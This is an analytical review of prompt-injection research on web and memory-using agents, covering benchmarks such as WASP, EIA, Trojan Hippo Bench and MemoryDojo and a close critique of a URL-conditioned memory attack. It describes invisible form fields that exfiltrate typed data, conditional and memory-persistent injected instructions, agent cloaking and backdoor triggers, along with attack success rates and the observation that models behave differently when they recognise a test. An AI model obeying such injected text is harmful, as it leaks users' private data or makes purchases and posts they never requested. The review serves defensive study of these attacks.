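Later results on WASP differ. Villa and Tan ran the plain-text attacks on a newer agent, with GPT-5.4-mini as their main model. Without their defence, the text diverted the agent in one of 42 cases, and the agent then changed the user's email address. In the original study, plain text diverted GPT-4o-mini in 28.6% of cases. *WARP*, by Li, Chew and colleagues, reports a much higher average attack success rate of 27.0% on WASP for six frontier models. That is above the highest overall completion rate in the original study, 16.7%, but below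 most of its overall diversion rates.

Li and colleagues also give a reason to distrust low attack success rates. A model that recognises a test may resist text that would fool it on a real site. When the researchers asked the models what each test run was for, the models classified more than half of the runs on WASP as evaluations. On another benchmark, DoomArena, telling the model that it was in an evaluation lowered the attack success rate by 10.9 percentage points, while an unrelated message of the same length had no such effect.

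They then wrote 50 more realistic tasks on a checked version of the WebArena sites, and the same six models had an average attack success rate of 80.7%. The new tasks were also harder, so recognising the test can't account for the whole difference. But the result shows that restricting the attacker to realistic places on the page doesn't make the rest of the test realistic. A model might still notice that the forum is oddly empty or that the post makes no sense.

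### EIA: what if the attacker controls the site?

*EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker near the other end of the table. It describes two ways an attacker could gain control of a page. A site developer could be dishonest, or an honest developer could use a software library that someone else has tampered with. As evidence for the second, it cites the backdoor found in XZ, a widely used component of Linux. That case shows that attackers do tamper with shared software, although XZ is not a tool for building web pages.

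Unlike a commenter, this attacker can add invisible form fields and scripts to a page. In the experiments, an invisible field contained a short instruction, and a script sent whatever the agent typed there to an outside server. The attacker didn't know the user's task, and the attack had to let the agent finish it normally so that the user wouldn't notice.

Liao and colleagues tested SeeAct, then one of the leading web agents, on saved pages from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on 137 real websites. They chose 177 steps where an agent would enter personal information. With GPT-4V as the model, the attack obtained a specific item, such as a name or email address, at up to 70% of the steps. These rates are for single steps on saved pages with a model from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current agents.

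The attacker also tried to obtain the user's entire request, but the invisible version of the attack never succeeded. SeeAct first describes its next action based on a screenshot, then uses the page's code to find the element it described. Invisible elements can affect only the second stage, so they could change which field the agent typed into but not what it decided to do. Making the added elements faintly visible raised the success rate from 0% to 16%.

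The lower figure is better evidence of a danger that agents add. Like the owner of a checkout page, a dishonest airline site needs no agent to obtain a customer's email address, because the customer has to enter it to book a flight. But even an attacker who owns the whole page would not normally see what the user told the agent unless the agent revealed it. That might include why the user is travelling, or other plans that the booking form does not cover.

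### How much of a real page do outsiders write?

Researchers who run experiments place the attacker's text themselves, so their results don't show how much of an ordinary page comes from people other than the site's owner. Iqbal measured part of this in September 2026. Iqbal sampled 1,386 of the 50,000 most popular websites, across 15 topics from news to shopping, and could load the home pages of 1,270. Software recorded which script had created or altered each element on the page.

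Browsers don't normally keep such a record. Their standard method attributes an element to a third party only if it is in a third party's frame or loads something, such as an image, from a third party. Anything else in the site's own document counts as the site's, even if another company's script wrote it. By this method, third parties accounted for 10% of the elements on an average page, compared with 22.7% when Iqbal also counted elements their scripts had created or changed. Across all the pages, 58.7% of third-party elements were wrongly attributed to the site under the standard method, and 86% of pages had at least one of these misattributed elements.

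The standard attribution missed 90.3% of the third-party elements that accept typed text and 92.2% of those that can submit a form. An agent that trusted everything the browser attributed to the site would therefore trust many forms from other companies.

The 58.7% figure, however, measures how often the browser names the wrong author, and almost all of the third parties involved are presumably ordinary suppliers, such as the companies that run cookie notices. It also includes elements that the site wrote but whose behaviour a third party's script changed, so the words an agent reads there may still be the site's. Iqbal identifies parties by their domain names, so it counts some companies' own domains as third parties. For example, it counts samsclubimages.com, where Sam's Club keeps images, as a third party.

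The measurement also leaves out the kettle seller, because Iqbal's method counts everything sent from the marketplace's server as the marketplace's own content. Home pages also probably contain fewer seller descriptions and reviews than product pages.

Villa and Tan counted user content and asked where it sits on the page. A browser stores a page as a tree, in which a section might contain a list, the list a review, and the review a paragraph. Every button or link has a path that runs from the top of the tree through the elements that contain it. Villa and Tan asked how often content from users, sellers or outside companies lies on such a path. If it rarely does, a defence can judge a button by its path alone, without reading anything the attacker wrote.

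One AI model labeled who owned each part of 5,664 pages and identified 90,408 pieces of untrusted content. Only 1,086 of them, or 1.2%, lay on the path to something an agent could click or fill in. In all but 94 of these, a second model found an earlier sign on the path that untrusted content was coming, such as a "Reviews" heading. Most of the 94 involved ordinary links, and only 15 involved buttons, input boxes or other controls.

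The 1.2% mostly reflects how a fairly small number of sites arrange their pages. Half of the 5,664 pages came from Mind2Web, which covers only 137 websites, and those pages supplied almost three quarters of the 90,408 pieces of untrusted content. The other half came from some of the most visited sites. Villa and Tan refer to more than 1,500 of these sites in their introduction but give 2,832 domains when they describe their method.

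The low figure is useful to someone designing a defence, but it doesn't make an ordinary agent any safer. A review of the kettle typically sits beside the "Add to Cart" button in the tree, not above it. An agent that receives the whole page reads both, so an attacker can use the review to tell it to press the button.

Iqbal found more than 200,000 third-party elements that an agent could click, which seems to conflict with Villa and Tan's results. This is partly because the two studies count different things. A reviewer can write a paragraph but cannot add a button to the page, while a company's script can add any number of buttons. The studies also identify authors differently. Villa and Tan's model infers authorship from clues in the page's code, and Iqbal objects that it will attribute a button written by another company's script to the site if nothing in the code shows otherwise. If that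 happened often in Villa and Tan's sample, the true share of untrusted content on these paths would be higher than 1.2%.

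## What does it mean for injected text to wait for a condition?

An agent may read the kettle seller's description while it is still comparing kettles, perhaps ten steps before the checkout page where the seller wants it to act. If the text asked for something strange at that point, the agent might be unable to do it, or might drop the shopping task and alert the user. Some threat models therefore let the attacker tie the request to a condition, so that the agent carries on normally until the condition is met.

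Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, call injected text conditional if it contains an instruction for the agent to follow only when a stated condition holds. The condition can be about what the user has asked for, who the user is, or the state of the system. In one of their examples, an invoice contains an instruction to send the invoice to a stranger, but only if the user wants to pay it. A user who asks for a summary does not meet the condition, but may meet it a minute later by asking the agent to pay.

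Conditionality is one of nine properties in their classification of prompt injection, each with two categories. The others include whether the user can see the text, whether the attacker splits it across several places, and whether it is meant to change what the agent remembers. Most of the nine depend on the user's task or the system as well as the text, because the same sentence can be an attack in one setting and a legitimate instruction in another. Conditionality depends only on the text, so researchers can label it without running the agent.

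Text can contain the word "if" and still not count as conditional. Chang and colleagues' rules exclude text that only puts actions in order, for example by asking the agent to do something after it finishes the user's task. They also exclude ordinary preconditions and any premise that the text itself has already settled. This last rule decided a case from a public red-teaming competition, in which the text told an agent to cancel an appointment whenever the answer to a sum was a certain number, then supplied a sum with that answer. An AI labeller called this conditional because of its wording, but the human label was unconditional because the supplied sum already met the condition. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a rule counting every stated condition would label this text conditional.

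Their rule is more useful for testing. Text whose only condition is that the agent finish its current task first can take effect in any test that runs to the end of the task, whereas text with an open condition may never take effect during the test.

### Conditions and memory

Injected text can also take effect later because the agent stores it. Persistence is how long the text or its effects last, while a condition determines when the agent is supposed to act. An attack can have either without the other.

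*Hidden in Memory* studies attacks in which text in a document, web page or code repository causes an assistant to store a made-up memory about the user, which can then affect many later conversations. Chang and colleagues call these attacks unconditional because the text states no condition.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that are both persistent and conditional. The attacker emails someone who uses an AI email assistant, and when the assistant reads the message, it stores the injected text in its long-term memory. The text has no visible effect until the user discusses finance, health, law, tax or identity documents, and then the assistant sends the attacker what the user wrote. The attacker cannot read or edit the memory directly, but knows the assistant's system prompt, its tools and how its memory works, and can refine the email on a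 copy of the system. After 100 ordinary sessions, the attack still succeeded in up to 85% of cases against GPT-5-mini and up to 100% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory.

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) assumes a much weaker attacker, who only publishes content and cannot query the agent or see its outputs. A user later gives the content to an agent and asks an unrelated question, and the agent may store a rule that applies to some future task, such as creating a calendar event. OpenClaw stored the rule in 73.7% of trials and Claude Code in 66.9%. In later sessions, the stored rule led to a leak of private information in 55.5% of trials on OpenClaw and 81.7% on Claude Code.

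These later rates apply only to agents whose memory already holds the rule. Multiplying the averages gives a very rough estimate that the whole sequence would work 41% of the time on OpenClaw and 55% on Claude Code, provided a user gives the agent the content and later asks for the right kind of task.

Memory can also restrict when injected text takes effect, even if the text states no condition. In Zou and colleagues' setup, an old page returns to the model's inputs only if the record of that task resembles the new task. The kettle seller's text might therefore take effect only if the memory system retrieves it and its stated condition then holds. Only the stated condition counts as conditionality in Chang and colleagues' sense.

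A condition can also determine whether the agent stores something at all. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack on memory into three steps: getting the agent to write to its memory, controlling what it writes, and getting it to retrieve the entry in a later session. In one of the paper's six classes of attack, the agent writes to memory once the user gives a common affirmative reply, of the kind people give without much thought.

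### Two public cases

Chang and colleagues classify six publicly documented attacks on real products, and label two of them conditional.

In the first, known as Terminal DNS, a command-line program with a built-in language model reads a spreadsheet in which one cell contains injected text. When the user asks about a particular customer, the model's answer includes data from other customers' rows, encoded in a form that makes the Mac's Terminal application send it out as part of a network lookup. The model never chooses a tool or performs an action, since the harm comes from how Terminal handles its answer.

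In the second case, Microsoft 365 Copilot summarises a seemingly ordinary document about Albert Einstein and asks whether the summary was helpful. Any positive or negative reply from the user meets the condition, and Copilot then stores a malicious instruction in its memory. The instruction affects later conversations, including responses that contain the user's secrets. The user gets a correct summary and has no obvious reason to be suspicious.

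The Copilot label does not quite fit the rules that Chang and colleagues give their AI labeller. For attacks on memory, the labeller must consider the behaviour that the stored instruction causes later and ignore the act of storing it. But in the Copilot attack, the user's reply is the condition for storing the instruction. Under a strict reading of the rules, the attack might be unconditional, unless the stored instruction has its own condition.

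Neither case involved a web page, but both show that conditional text has worked against real products as well as in benchmarks.

### Who checks the condition?

When an attacker controls only text, the model has to check the condition, because text on a page can't. The model must read the condition, remember it while it works, and judge whether it holds. It may act too early or overlook the condition. An attacker with more control can have something other than the model check it.

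| What checks the condition | What the check can use | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| The model, after reading injected text | Anything among its inputs, including the user's request | Text that the agent reads |
| A script in the page | The page's content and what the visitor does there | Code that runs in the page |
| A web server | The visitor's network address, declared name and other technical signs | The server, or a service that delivers its pages |
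| The system that retrieves memories | How closely the current page or task resembles a stored entry | The content of some stored entries |
| A model with a trained-in backdoor | A trigger that the model learned in training | Part of the model's training |

The model is probably the least dependable of these, but it often has the most information. A server can detect that a visitor is an agent, but not that the agent's user has just mentioned a tax return. Das and colleagues' attack relies on the model to recognise when a conversation has turned to a sensitive topic. So an attacker who can only write text can use some conditions that an attacker with a server could not check in code.

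Writing a condition as text also has a disadvantage for the attacker. The model has to read the condition to follow it, so a moderator or researcher who looks at the same material can read it too, even before the condition is met.

A server can avoid this by showing the inspector a different page. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes an attacker who controls a web server and looks for signs that a visitor is an AI agent, such as traces of browser-automation software. The server then sends humans a harmless page and agents a malicious one, which is called cloaking. In a small demonstration on an internal website, the attack worked on the coding tool Cursor with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The kettle seller couldn't do this, because the marketplace's server controls which page each visitor receives.

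Some popular websites treat agents differently from browsers, but few show them special text. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) compared what 4,705 sites sent to a browser with what they sent to an otherwise identical visitor that identified itself as an AI agent. When the visitor called itself ChatGPT-User, 21.2% of the sites refused it and 4.6% sent it an altered page. Most of the alterations were not specific to AI, since 2.9% of sites also altered the page for an unknown bot.

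Chen and colleagues found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text that browsers did not receive. Three gave AI readers documentation or an introduction to it. The fourth, a major news publisher, added a bank's sponsored copy. None resembles Zychlinski's attack, although a survey of popular sites would probably miss a site built to attack agents.

A backdoor puts the check for the condition inside the model. The model has learned to misbehave when it encounters a certain trigger, so the page need not contain any instructions. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) distinguishes attacks that corrupt the model during training from those that corrupt an agent's memory while it is in use. Zou and colleagues object that an earlier backdoor attack on agents required victims to download and run a model that the attacker had fine-tuned. An attacker who can only post a product description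 cannot make victims do that.

In *MemVenom*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), the agent's memory system checks the condition. They call their attacker black-box because the attacker cannot see or change the model or the retrieval software. The attacker can still insert a few entries, made of text and images, into the agent's memory. A visual trigger on the current page makes the system likely to retrieve those entries, which then steer the agent towards the attacker's goal. The highest success rate was 99.15%, for a GPT-5.4 agent and a phishing goal. With the same model and agent design, the rate was 22.52% when the goal was to leak private data.

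Zou and colleagues explicitly assume that their attacker lacks this access to memory. Zhang and colleagues justify it by noting that agents may build their memories partly from untrusted web pages, shared collections or third-party data. They list only capabilities over the memory for their attacker, but the attack also needs the trigger to appear on a page that the agent visits. The 99.15% is therefore not evidence about what the kettle seller could achieve.

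### Conditions on the page and conditions in the agent

Zou and colleagues distinguish conditions on observable features, such as a pattern in the URL, from conditions on "un-observable task state", such as whether the agent is struggling with its task.

A URL condition is easy to judge because the harness gives the model the current address at every step, so the model only has to compare it with the address in the injected text. Researchers can also read the log to find the exact step at which the condition began to hold.

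The model has to infer that the agent is struggling from its own recent history, because the observation doesn't include this information. For example, it might have pressed the same button three times without the page changing. Two models, or two researchers reading the log, might judge the same history differently. Testing such a condition also takes more work, because the researchers have to make the agent struggle. Zou and colleagues did this by making its clicks, scrolling and typing misfire.

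The capabilities listed in the paper's appendix let an attacker set conditions only on things the agent can observe. A condition that the agent is struggling arguably goes beyond this, although failed clicks do leave visible traces in the agent's observations.

A condition can also depend on the user's request, which the model can see and the attacker can't. The kettle seller doesn't know whether a given shopper will visit a forum next week, but can write text that applies only to shoppers who do. The condition can make up for some of what the attacker doesn't know. A threat model in which the attacker knows nothing about the user's tasks but can write conditional text is therefore less restrictive than it appears.

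### How often do benchmarks test conditional text?

Chang and colleagues applied their nine properties to nine benchmarks of prompt injection, including WASP and *Trojan Hippo Bench*. They chose the benchmarks for variety, not to cover the whole field. In most of the benchmarks, most attacks use text that the user could see and understand directly, that comes in one piece, that states no condition, and that doesn't try to change the agent's memory. Conditional attacks appear mainly in benchmarks designed to study them, and *Trojan Hippo Bench* is the only one of the nine built around them.

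The number of test cases is a poor measure of this kind of coverage. LLMail-Inject, one of the nine benchmarks, contains 208,095 different attack texts from a public competition, but they all belong to four scenarios, and Chang and colleagues label the benchmark by those scenarios.

They also checked which properties occur together. Nine properties form 36 pairs, and each pair allows four combinations of categories, which makes 144 combinations in total:

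$$\binom{9}{2} \times 2^2 = 144$$

No benchmark covered 19 of the 144 combinations, or 13.2%. Most of these gaps are among the 36 combinations in which both categories need extra attack construction or extra system capabilities, according to Chang and colleagues. Examples of such categories are conditional text and text split across several places. The benchmarks left out 15 of these 36 combinations, or 41.7%, but only 4 of the other 108.

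The 13.2% is a generous measure of coverage, because one benchmark is enough to count a combination as tested. It does not measure how many attacks in the benchmarks are conditional, or how many combinations of three or more properties are tested. Nine properties give 512 complete combinations, and Chang and colleagues did not try to measure coverage of them all.

### What a test misses when the condition never holds

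Let $q$ be the share of test cases in which the condition holds. Let $s_1$ be the attack success rate in those cases and $s_0$ the rate in all the others. The overall rate that a study reports is

$$q\,s_1 + (1-q)\,s_0$$

If the condition never holds, $q$ is zero and the reported rate is $s_0$, no matter how often the agent would obey the text if the condition did hold. An attacker who writes conditional text wants $s_0$ to be close to zero, because an agent that acts too early may give the attack away. Testers who never meet the condition should therefore expect a low score even from a successful conditional attack.

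If the condition holds only occasionally, the reported attack success rate can be low even when the agent obeys the injected text every time the condition is met. Suppose the condition holds in 10 of 200 test cases and the agent obeys the text in all 10. The reported rate is 5%, but the rate when the condition holds is 100%. A study can avoid this confusion by reporting how many cases met the condition and the success rate in those cases.

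Some defences have the same weakness because they test the agent while it works. They may run it again with the user's task hidden, or give it a question with a known answer, and look for signs that injected text has influenced it. Chang and colleagues point out that conditional text stays inactive if the substitute task doesn't meet its condition.

They also ran an experiment that suggests existing tests miss some attacks. They took 40 user tasks from the office-work part of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, and paired each with a randomly chosen attack. An AI model rewrote each attack so that it was conditional, related to the user's task, and aimed only at changing the content of the agent's work without adding actions. None of the original attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, but 7 of the 40 rewritten ones did (17.5%). With MELON, a defence that reruns the agent with the user's task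 hidden, the number of successful attacks rose from 0 to 8 (20%). For the older GPT-4o mini with no defence, the success rate rose from 0% to 45%.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this increase came from the conditions, because the rewriting gave the attacks three properties at once and, in some cases, also changed the user tasks, attacker goals or success criteria. Chang and colleagues therefore call the differences descriptive and do not attribute them to any one property. To isolate the effect of a condition, researchers would need to keep the requested action the same and compare the text with and without its condition, both when the condition holds and when it doesn't.

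## What happened when URL-conditioned text was tested across websites?

Zou and colleagues tested their memory attack on pairs of tasks. In task A, the agent reads the attacker's text on one website. In task B, it works on a different website with the record of task A in its context. The condition in the attacker's text can now be met because the agent is at the second website's URL.

In the most successful configuration, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 32.5% of cases. To get that figure, the researchers put the text into the agent's memory themselves and made its clicks and typing malfunction, neither of which the attacker can do under their threat model.

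### How the experiment worked

The experiment used copies of a shop, a classifieds site and a Reddit-style forum from WebArena and its successor, VisualWebArena. *VisualWebArena* (2024) describes its sites as self-hosted applications with text and images taken from real websites. The same action on the same page has the same result in every run.

Zou and colleagues first ran all the tasks without any injected text and listed the products, posts and listings the agent came across. They used software that compares meanings to match these items with the descriptions of tasks on other sites. A task that involved looking at kettles might be paired with one about posting a kettle review on the forum. This gave between 280 and 283 pairs of tasks for each model, in three directions: shop to forum, forum to shop, and forum to classifieds site.

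They define the attacker's aim formally. Let $m_A$ be the stored record of task A, which contains the attacker's text $x$, and let $g$ be the action the attacker wants. The attacker chooses $x$ to maximise

$$\Pr\bigl[g \in \text{Traj}(\pi, T_B, E_B, m_A)\bigr]$$

where $\text{Traj}$ is everything that agent $\pi$ observes, thinks and does while it performs task $T_B$ on site $E_B$. The text must also leave the outcome of task A unchanged, so that the user notices nothing. The experiment tried three kinds of text and did not search for the best possible one, so a more persuasive text might succeed more often.

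Of the three kinds of instruction tested, one was plain, one claimed authority, and one asked the agent to act only if it was having difficulty. All three also depended on the address of the second site. Each asked the agent to open an address that stood for posting a favourable review on the forum or buying a product on one of the other two sites.

The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, and three of Alibaba's Qwen models. In some runs, the researchers also simulated faults in which some clicks did nothing, scrolling went the wrong way and typed text came out garbled. In one log, each letter the agent typed had turned into the next letter of the alphabet. The researchers raised the agent's step limit from 15 to 37 in the runs with faults.

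### Which texts worked on which models

The table gives attack success rates from the main experiment, in which every agent had the text in its memory.

| Model | Kind of text | Faults | Shop to forum | Forum to shop | Forum to classifieds | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Depends on difficulties | Yes | 53.4% | 26.9% | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Plain | No | 12.6% | 0% | 0% | 4.6% |
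| GPT-5.2 | Depends on difficulties | Yes | 9.5% | 31.2% | 32.1% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Claims authority | No | 14.3% | 12.9% | 42.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Plain | No | 0% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Plain | No | 40.0% | 11.8% | 2.4% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Depends on difficulties | Yes | 9.4% | 12.9% | 14.3% | about 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Claims authority | No | 0% | 6.5% | 11.9% | 5.7% |
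| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Depends on difficulties | Yes | 0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | about 1% |

The wording made a large difference even when the attacker's powers stayed the same. Claiming authority raised the rate on GPT-5.2 from 1.8% to 22.3%, but lowered it on GPT-5-mini from 4.6% to 2.5% and on GPT-OSS-120B from 19.5% to 14.5%. An attacker who didn't know which model a shopper used couldn't reliably pick the best text. The "up to" figures in the paper's abstract come from the most successful configuration for each model, so they are higher than this attacker should expect on average.

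Zou and colleagues suggest that GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B were most vulnerable in the shop-to-forum direction because posting a review is less serious than buying something. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern in two of its three rows, so this can't be the full explanation.

They also conclude that more capable models are not necessarily more secure, and GPT-5.2's 22.3% without any faults supports this. A weaker model might resist an attack only because it fails to find the text in a long record. To test this, they gave each model a record containing the authority-claiming text and asked it to find the hidden instruction. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-32B always found it, Qwen2.5-VL-72B found it in 98.9% of cases, GPT-5-mini in 42.5% and GPT-OSS-120B in 6.7%.

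The result for GPT-OSS-120B is hard to believe. Zou and colleagues attribute its "apparent immunity" to its failure to recall the text, but it obeyed the same kind of text in 14.5% of the main runs, more than twice the rate at which it found the text in this test. They mention that GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5-mini sometimes returned empty answers, which probably explains much of the discrepancy. The test is more informative about Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which nearly always found the text but almost never obeyed it.

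### How often did the agent act too early?

For ten combinations of model and text, Zou and colleagues also ran the whole sequence, with the agent browsing freely in task A. The agent acted during task A in at most 0.7% of runs. It never acted during task A in eight of the combinations, and there were three cases in total in the other two.

A near-zero rate in task A is weak evidence that a model followed the URL condition if the model also ignored the text in task B. The best evidence comes from GPT-OSS-120B, which never acted on the plain text in task A but did in about 38 of 282 runs of task B. Part of that difference could be due to placement, since the text was on a current page in task A and in an old record in task B. Testing the text without the condition would show how much the condition contributed.

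None of the ten combinations involved GPT-5.2. For that model, the researchers inserted the text into records of clean runs, so GPT-5.2 never read it during task A. If it had, it might have acted early, or noticed the text and warned the user. The record would then have included its suspicions, which might have made it more careful in task B.

### Exposure and compliance

An attack on a web agent can fail because the agent never sees the text or because it sees the text and doesn't obey. The first is a matter of exposure and the second of compliance. In the full runs with GPT-OSS-120B and the plain text, the agent met the text in 75.2% of runs, about 212 of 282. It later did what the attacker wanted in 17.9% of those. The overall attack success rate is the product:

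$$0.752 \times 0.179 \approx 0.135$$

The 13.5% is lower than the 19.5% in the table because the main experiment set exposure to 100%. This made the experiment cheaper and kept differences in browsing from affecting the results.

Zou and colleagues compare the main figures with compliance in the full runs. The two rates are 19.5% and 17.9% for GPT-OSS-120B with the plain text, and 4.6% and 6.1% for GPT-5-mini. The largest gap in ten comparisons is four percentage points, which is reasonably good agreement given that many of the rates are based on only a few successes. This supports using the main figures to estimate compliance, but they still overstate how often the whole attack would work.

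The reply also doesn't cover the highest figures, because the full runs had no simulated faults and left out GPT-5.2. In those runs, GPT-5-mini encountered the text between 61.1% and 75.7% of the time. If it encountered the text equally often before a task B with faults, its 32.5% would fall to between 20% and 25%.

Even these exposure rates are higher than a real attacker could expect, because the researchers chose where to put the text after seeing which items the agent had come across in an earlier run of the same task. The agent still missed the text at least about a quarter of the time. The kettle seller has one listing among many and can't see which ones a shopper's agent opens.

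There are good reasons to study compliance separately, though. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents that use both a browser and the rest of the computer. GPT-4o often failed to reach the page with the injected text. They argue that this failure doesn't show how it would behave on the page, so they started most tests there. In tests that began at the start of the task, attacks succeeded 83% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 50% of the time against the newer Claude Opus 4.6, so these newer agents evidently reached the page in many of the tests.

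### What happens between reading and obeying?

An attack through memory has two further stages, because the system must store the text and later retrieve it:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{stored} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{obeyed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Zou and colleagues' design sets both of these extra probabilities to one. Their agent stores every page word for word, and their harness always supplies the record of task A when task B begins, without using a retrieval system. They justify this by arguing that the paired tasks resemble each other, so a real system would naturally retrieve the record. This is plausible when an agent has few records, but less so when it has hundreds from old tasks on similar subjects.

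Later work on other agents gives some idea of what the two stages do. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems that process what they store, for example by extracting facts or linking notes. The agent, GPT-5.6-Luna, worked through sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and the attacker's text appeared once, in a tool result during the first task. The table shows the results for the simpler of the paper's two sets of attack texts, for sequences with only one type of task.

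| Memory system | Text stored in some form | Text retrieved in later tasks | Agent acted, when retrieved | Agent acted, all later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% |

Processing the memory didn't reliably remove the text. Only Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts, often failed to store it. The systems differed more in retrieval than in storage. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the text exactly, but its search returned short facts that didn't include it.

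Retrieval became much less likely when Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations before a sequence of mixed tasks. The systems then retrieved the text in between 5.3% and 44.2% of later tasks. The agent acted on it in at most 5.3% of tasks, and never with Letta. This is evidence against treating retrieval as certain, although their agents used tools rather than web pages.

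With Memora and a full memory, the agent acted in only 5.3% of later tasks, but it acted at least once in 45.2% of the sequences. A stored text can influence the agent each time the system retrieves it. Zou and colleagues score one later task for each pair, so their rates don't measure the risk from a text that stays in memory for months.

*Hidden in Memory* also tested memory that a model or separate program manages. It reports that GPT-5.5 stored the attacker's made-up memory in up to 99.8% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 15 of the 200 cases that aimed at an agent's actions. That was too few to measure the later stages well, so the researchers tested those stages separately with memories they had planted. Zou and colleagues' construction also makes it possible to measure the later stages when few memories are stored, but the later rates alone don't show how rarely Sonnet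 4.6 stored the made-up memory.

Compliance also depends on what the attacker asks for. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini on shopping tasks with a memory and files that lasted between sessions. The agent saved the attacker's material in 68.4% of cases. The material came back in 84.6% of those, and affected the agent in 88.4% of the cases where it came back, for an overall rate of 50.9%. But the rate was 88.9% when the attacker wanted to change a fact the agent relied on, 26.2% for changing its actions, and zero for changing a preference. The agent received the attacker's material as a request, which is more direct than a product description, so the 50.9% doesn't contradict the 4.6% that Zou and colleagues found for the same model with plain text.

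### Who causes the faults?

The attacker in Zou and colleagues' threat model can write text but can't make a click fail. Without faults such as failed clicks, text conditioned on the agent's difficulties succeeded in 3.6% of cases on GPT-5-mini and 6.4% on GPT-5.2. With faults, the rates were 32.5% and 23.4%. The two highest overall rates in the paper therefore depend on faults that the attacker can't cause and would have to wait for. Both also depend on the agent's difficulties as a condition, which arguably goes beyond the observable features that the threat model allows.

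High rates didn't always require faults. GPT-5.2's rate was 22.3% with the authority-claiming text, almost as high as its rate with faults, and GPT-OSS-120B's rate was 19.5% with the plain text. These results fit the attacker's listed powers better than the results with faults do.

Zou and colleagues argue that ordinary problems such as slow networks, complicated pages and ambiguous instructions could have the same effect as their faults, but they didn't test this. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) takes its faults from earlier studies of common web problems: slow or failed connections, server errors, and scripts that load late and leave buttons broken. A broken button resembles the dropped clicks that Zou and colleagues simulated, but their reversed scrolling and scrambled typing have no counterpart in *WAREX*. Kara and colleagues also expected an agent to recover by refreshing the page,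 as a person would. The faults in *WAREX* significantly reduced web agents' success on ordinary tasks, so it is realistic to assume that agents will run into some kind of trouble. How often real websites cause the kind that Zou and colleagues simulated remains unknown.

The cause of the increase is also uncertain. Zou and colleagues conclude that "frustrated" agents are more willing to follow questionable instructions. But the text contained an instruction to act if the agent was having difficulties, and the faults made that condition true. A conditional instruction should succeed more often when its condition holds, even if the agent is just as cautious in general. The higher step limit also gave the agent more opportunities to act. Running the plain text with the same faults and step limit would help separate these explanations.

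Zou and colleagues checked whether agents noticed the faults. They had GPT-5.4 read the logs of three of the agents and counted only clear diagnoses, such as a remark that the site was scrambling what the agent typed. GPT-5.2 noticed the faults more often and also completed more tasks despite them. The researchers link this awareness to its vulnerability, which makes sense because the text asks the agent to recognise its own difficulties. But GPT-5-mini was less aware and obeyed the text more often, so awareness alone can't explain the differences between models.

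### What the attacker needs to know about task B

For pairs that went from the forum to a selling site, the researchers chose the product to promote from the items the agent would encounter in task B. An attacker who doesn't know the user's tasks couldn't do this. Such an attacker could promote some other product, but the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would be as likely to buy something unrelated to its task.

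This matters most for GPT-5.2. Based on the rates for each direction, about 56 of its 66 successes with faults came from these pairs, as did 48 of its 63 with the authority-claiming text. In the shop-to-forum direction, the product came from task A, so the attacker could be a seller promoting their own goods, like the kettle seller. Without faults, the highest rates in the table for this direction are 40.0% for GPT-OSS-120B, 14.3% for GPT-5.2, 12.6% for GPT-5-mini and zero for Qwen3-VL-32B. These are probably the best figures in the paper for an attacker with only the listed powers, though they assume that the agent has read the text and that its memory system has retrieved it.

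The threat model also leaves out how the target site works. The test counts an attack as successful when the agent issues the requested action, which is to open an address. The addresses represent a completed purchase or a posted review, but on a well-designed site, opening an address doesn't buy or post anything, because the site normally requires the visitor to submit a form. The results therefore measure how often the agent would open an address the attacker chose, which could still be dangerous if the address led to a malicious page. WASP's stricter measure checked whether the site's final state had changed.

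Opening an address also takes only one step, so the agents' low success at ordinary tasks offers less protection here than similar incompetence did in WASP, where it stopped many attacks partway. An agent that can't finish a purchase can still open an address. Low task success might even help the attacker if the text tells the agent to act only when it has difficulties, since a weak agent can get stuck without any simulated faults. That could explain some of the 3.6% and 6.4%, but so could models that acted without checking the condition.

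Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically evaluate defences. They argue that site permissions wouldn't stop the attack, because the agent has permission to use the second site by the time it acts, and that a check on inputs at the start of a task could miss text that arrives from memory. They did try one simple change that might have helped, repeating the user's request to GPT-5.2 with every observation instead of showing it only at the start of the task. The attack success rate rose slightly, from 1.8% to 2.5% for the plain text and from 22.3% to 25.2% for the text that claimed authority.

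## What does knowledge of the agent's actions give the attacker?

Zou and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the general structure of web agents and their common actions, which they list as goto, click, type and scroll. Goto opens a given address, and every injected text in their main experiment included a request for the agent to use it. Under this assumption, the kettle seller knows that a shopper's agent can press buttons, fill in forms and open addresses, and knows roughly what the harness calls these operations.

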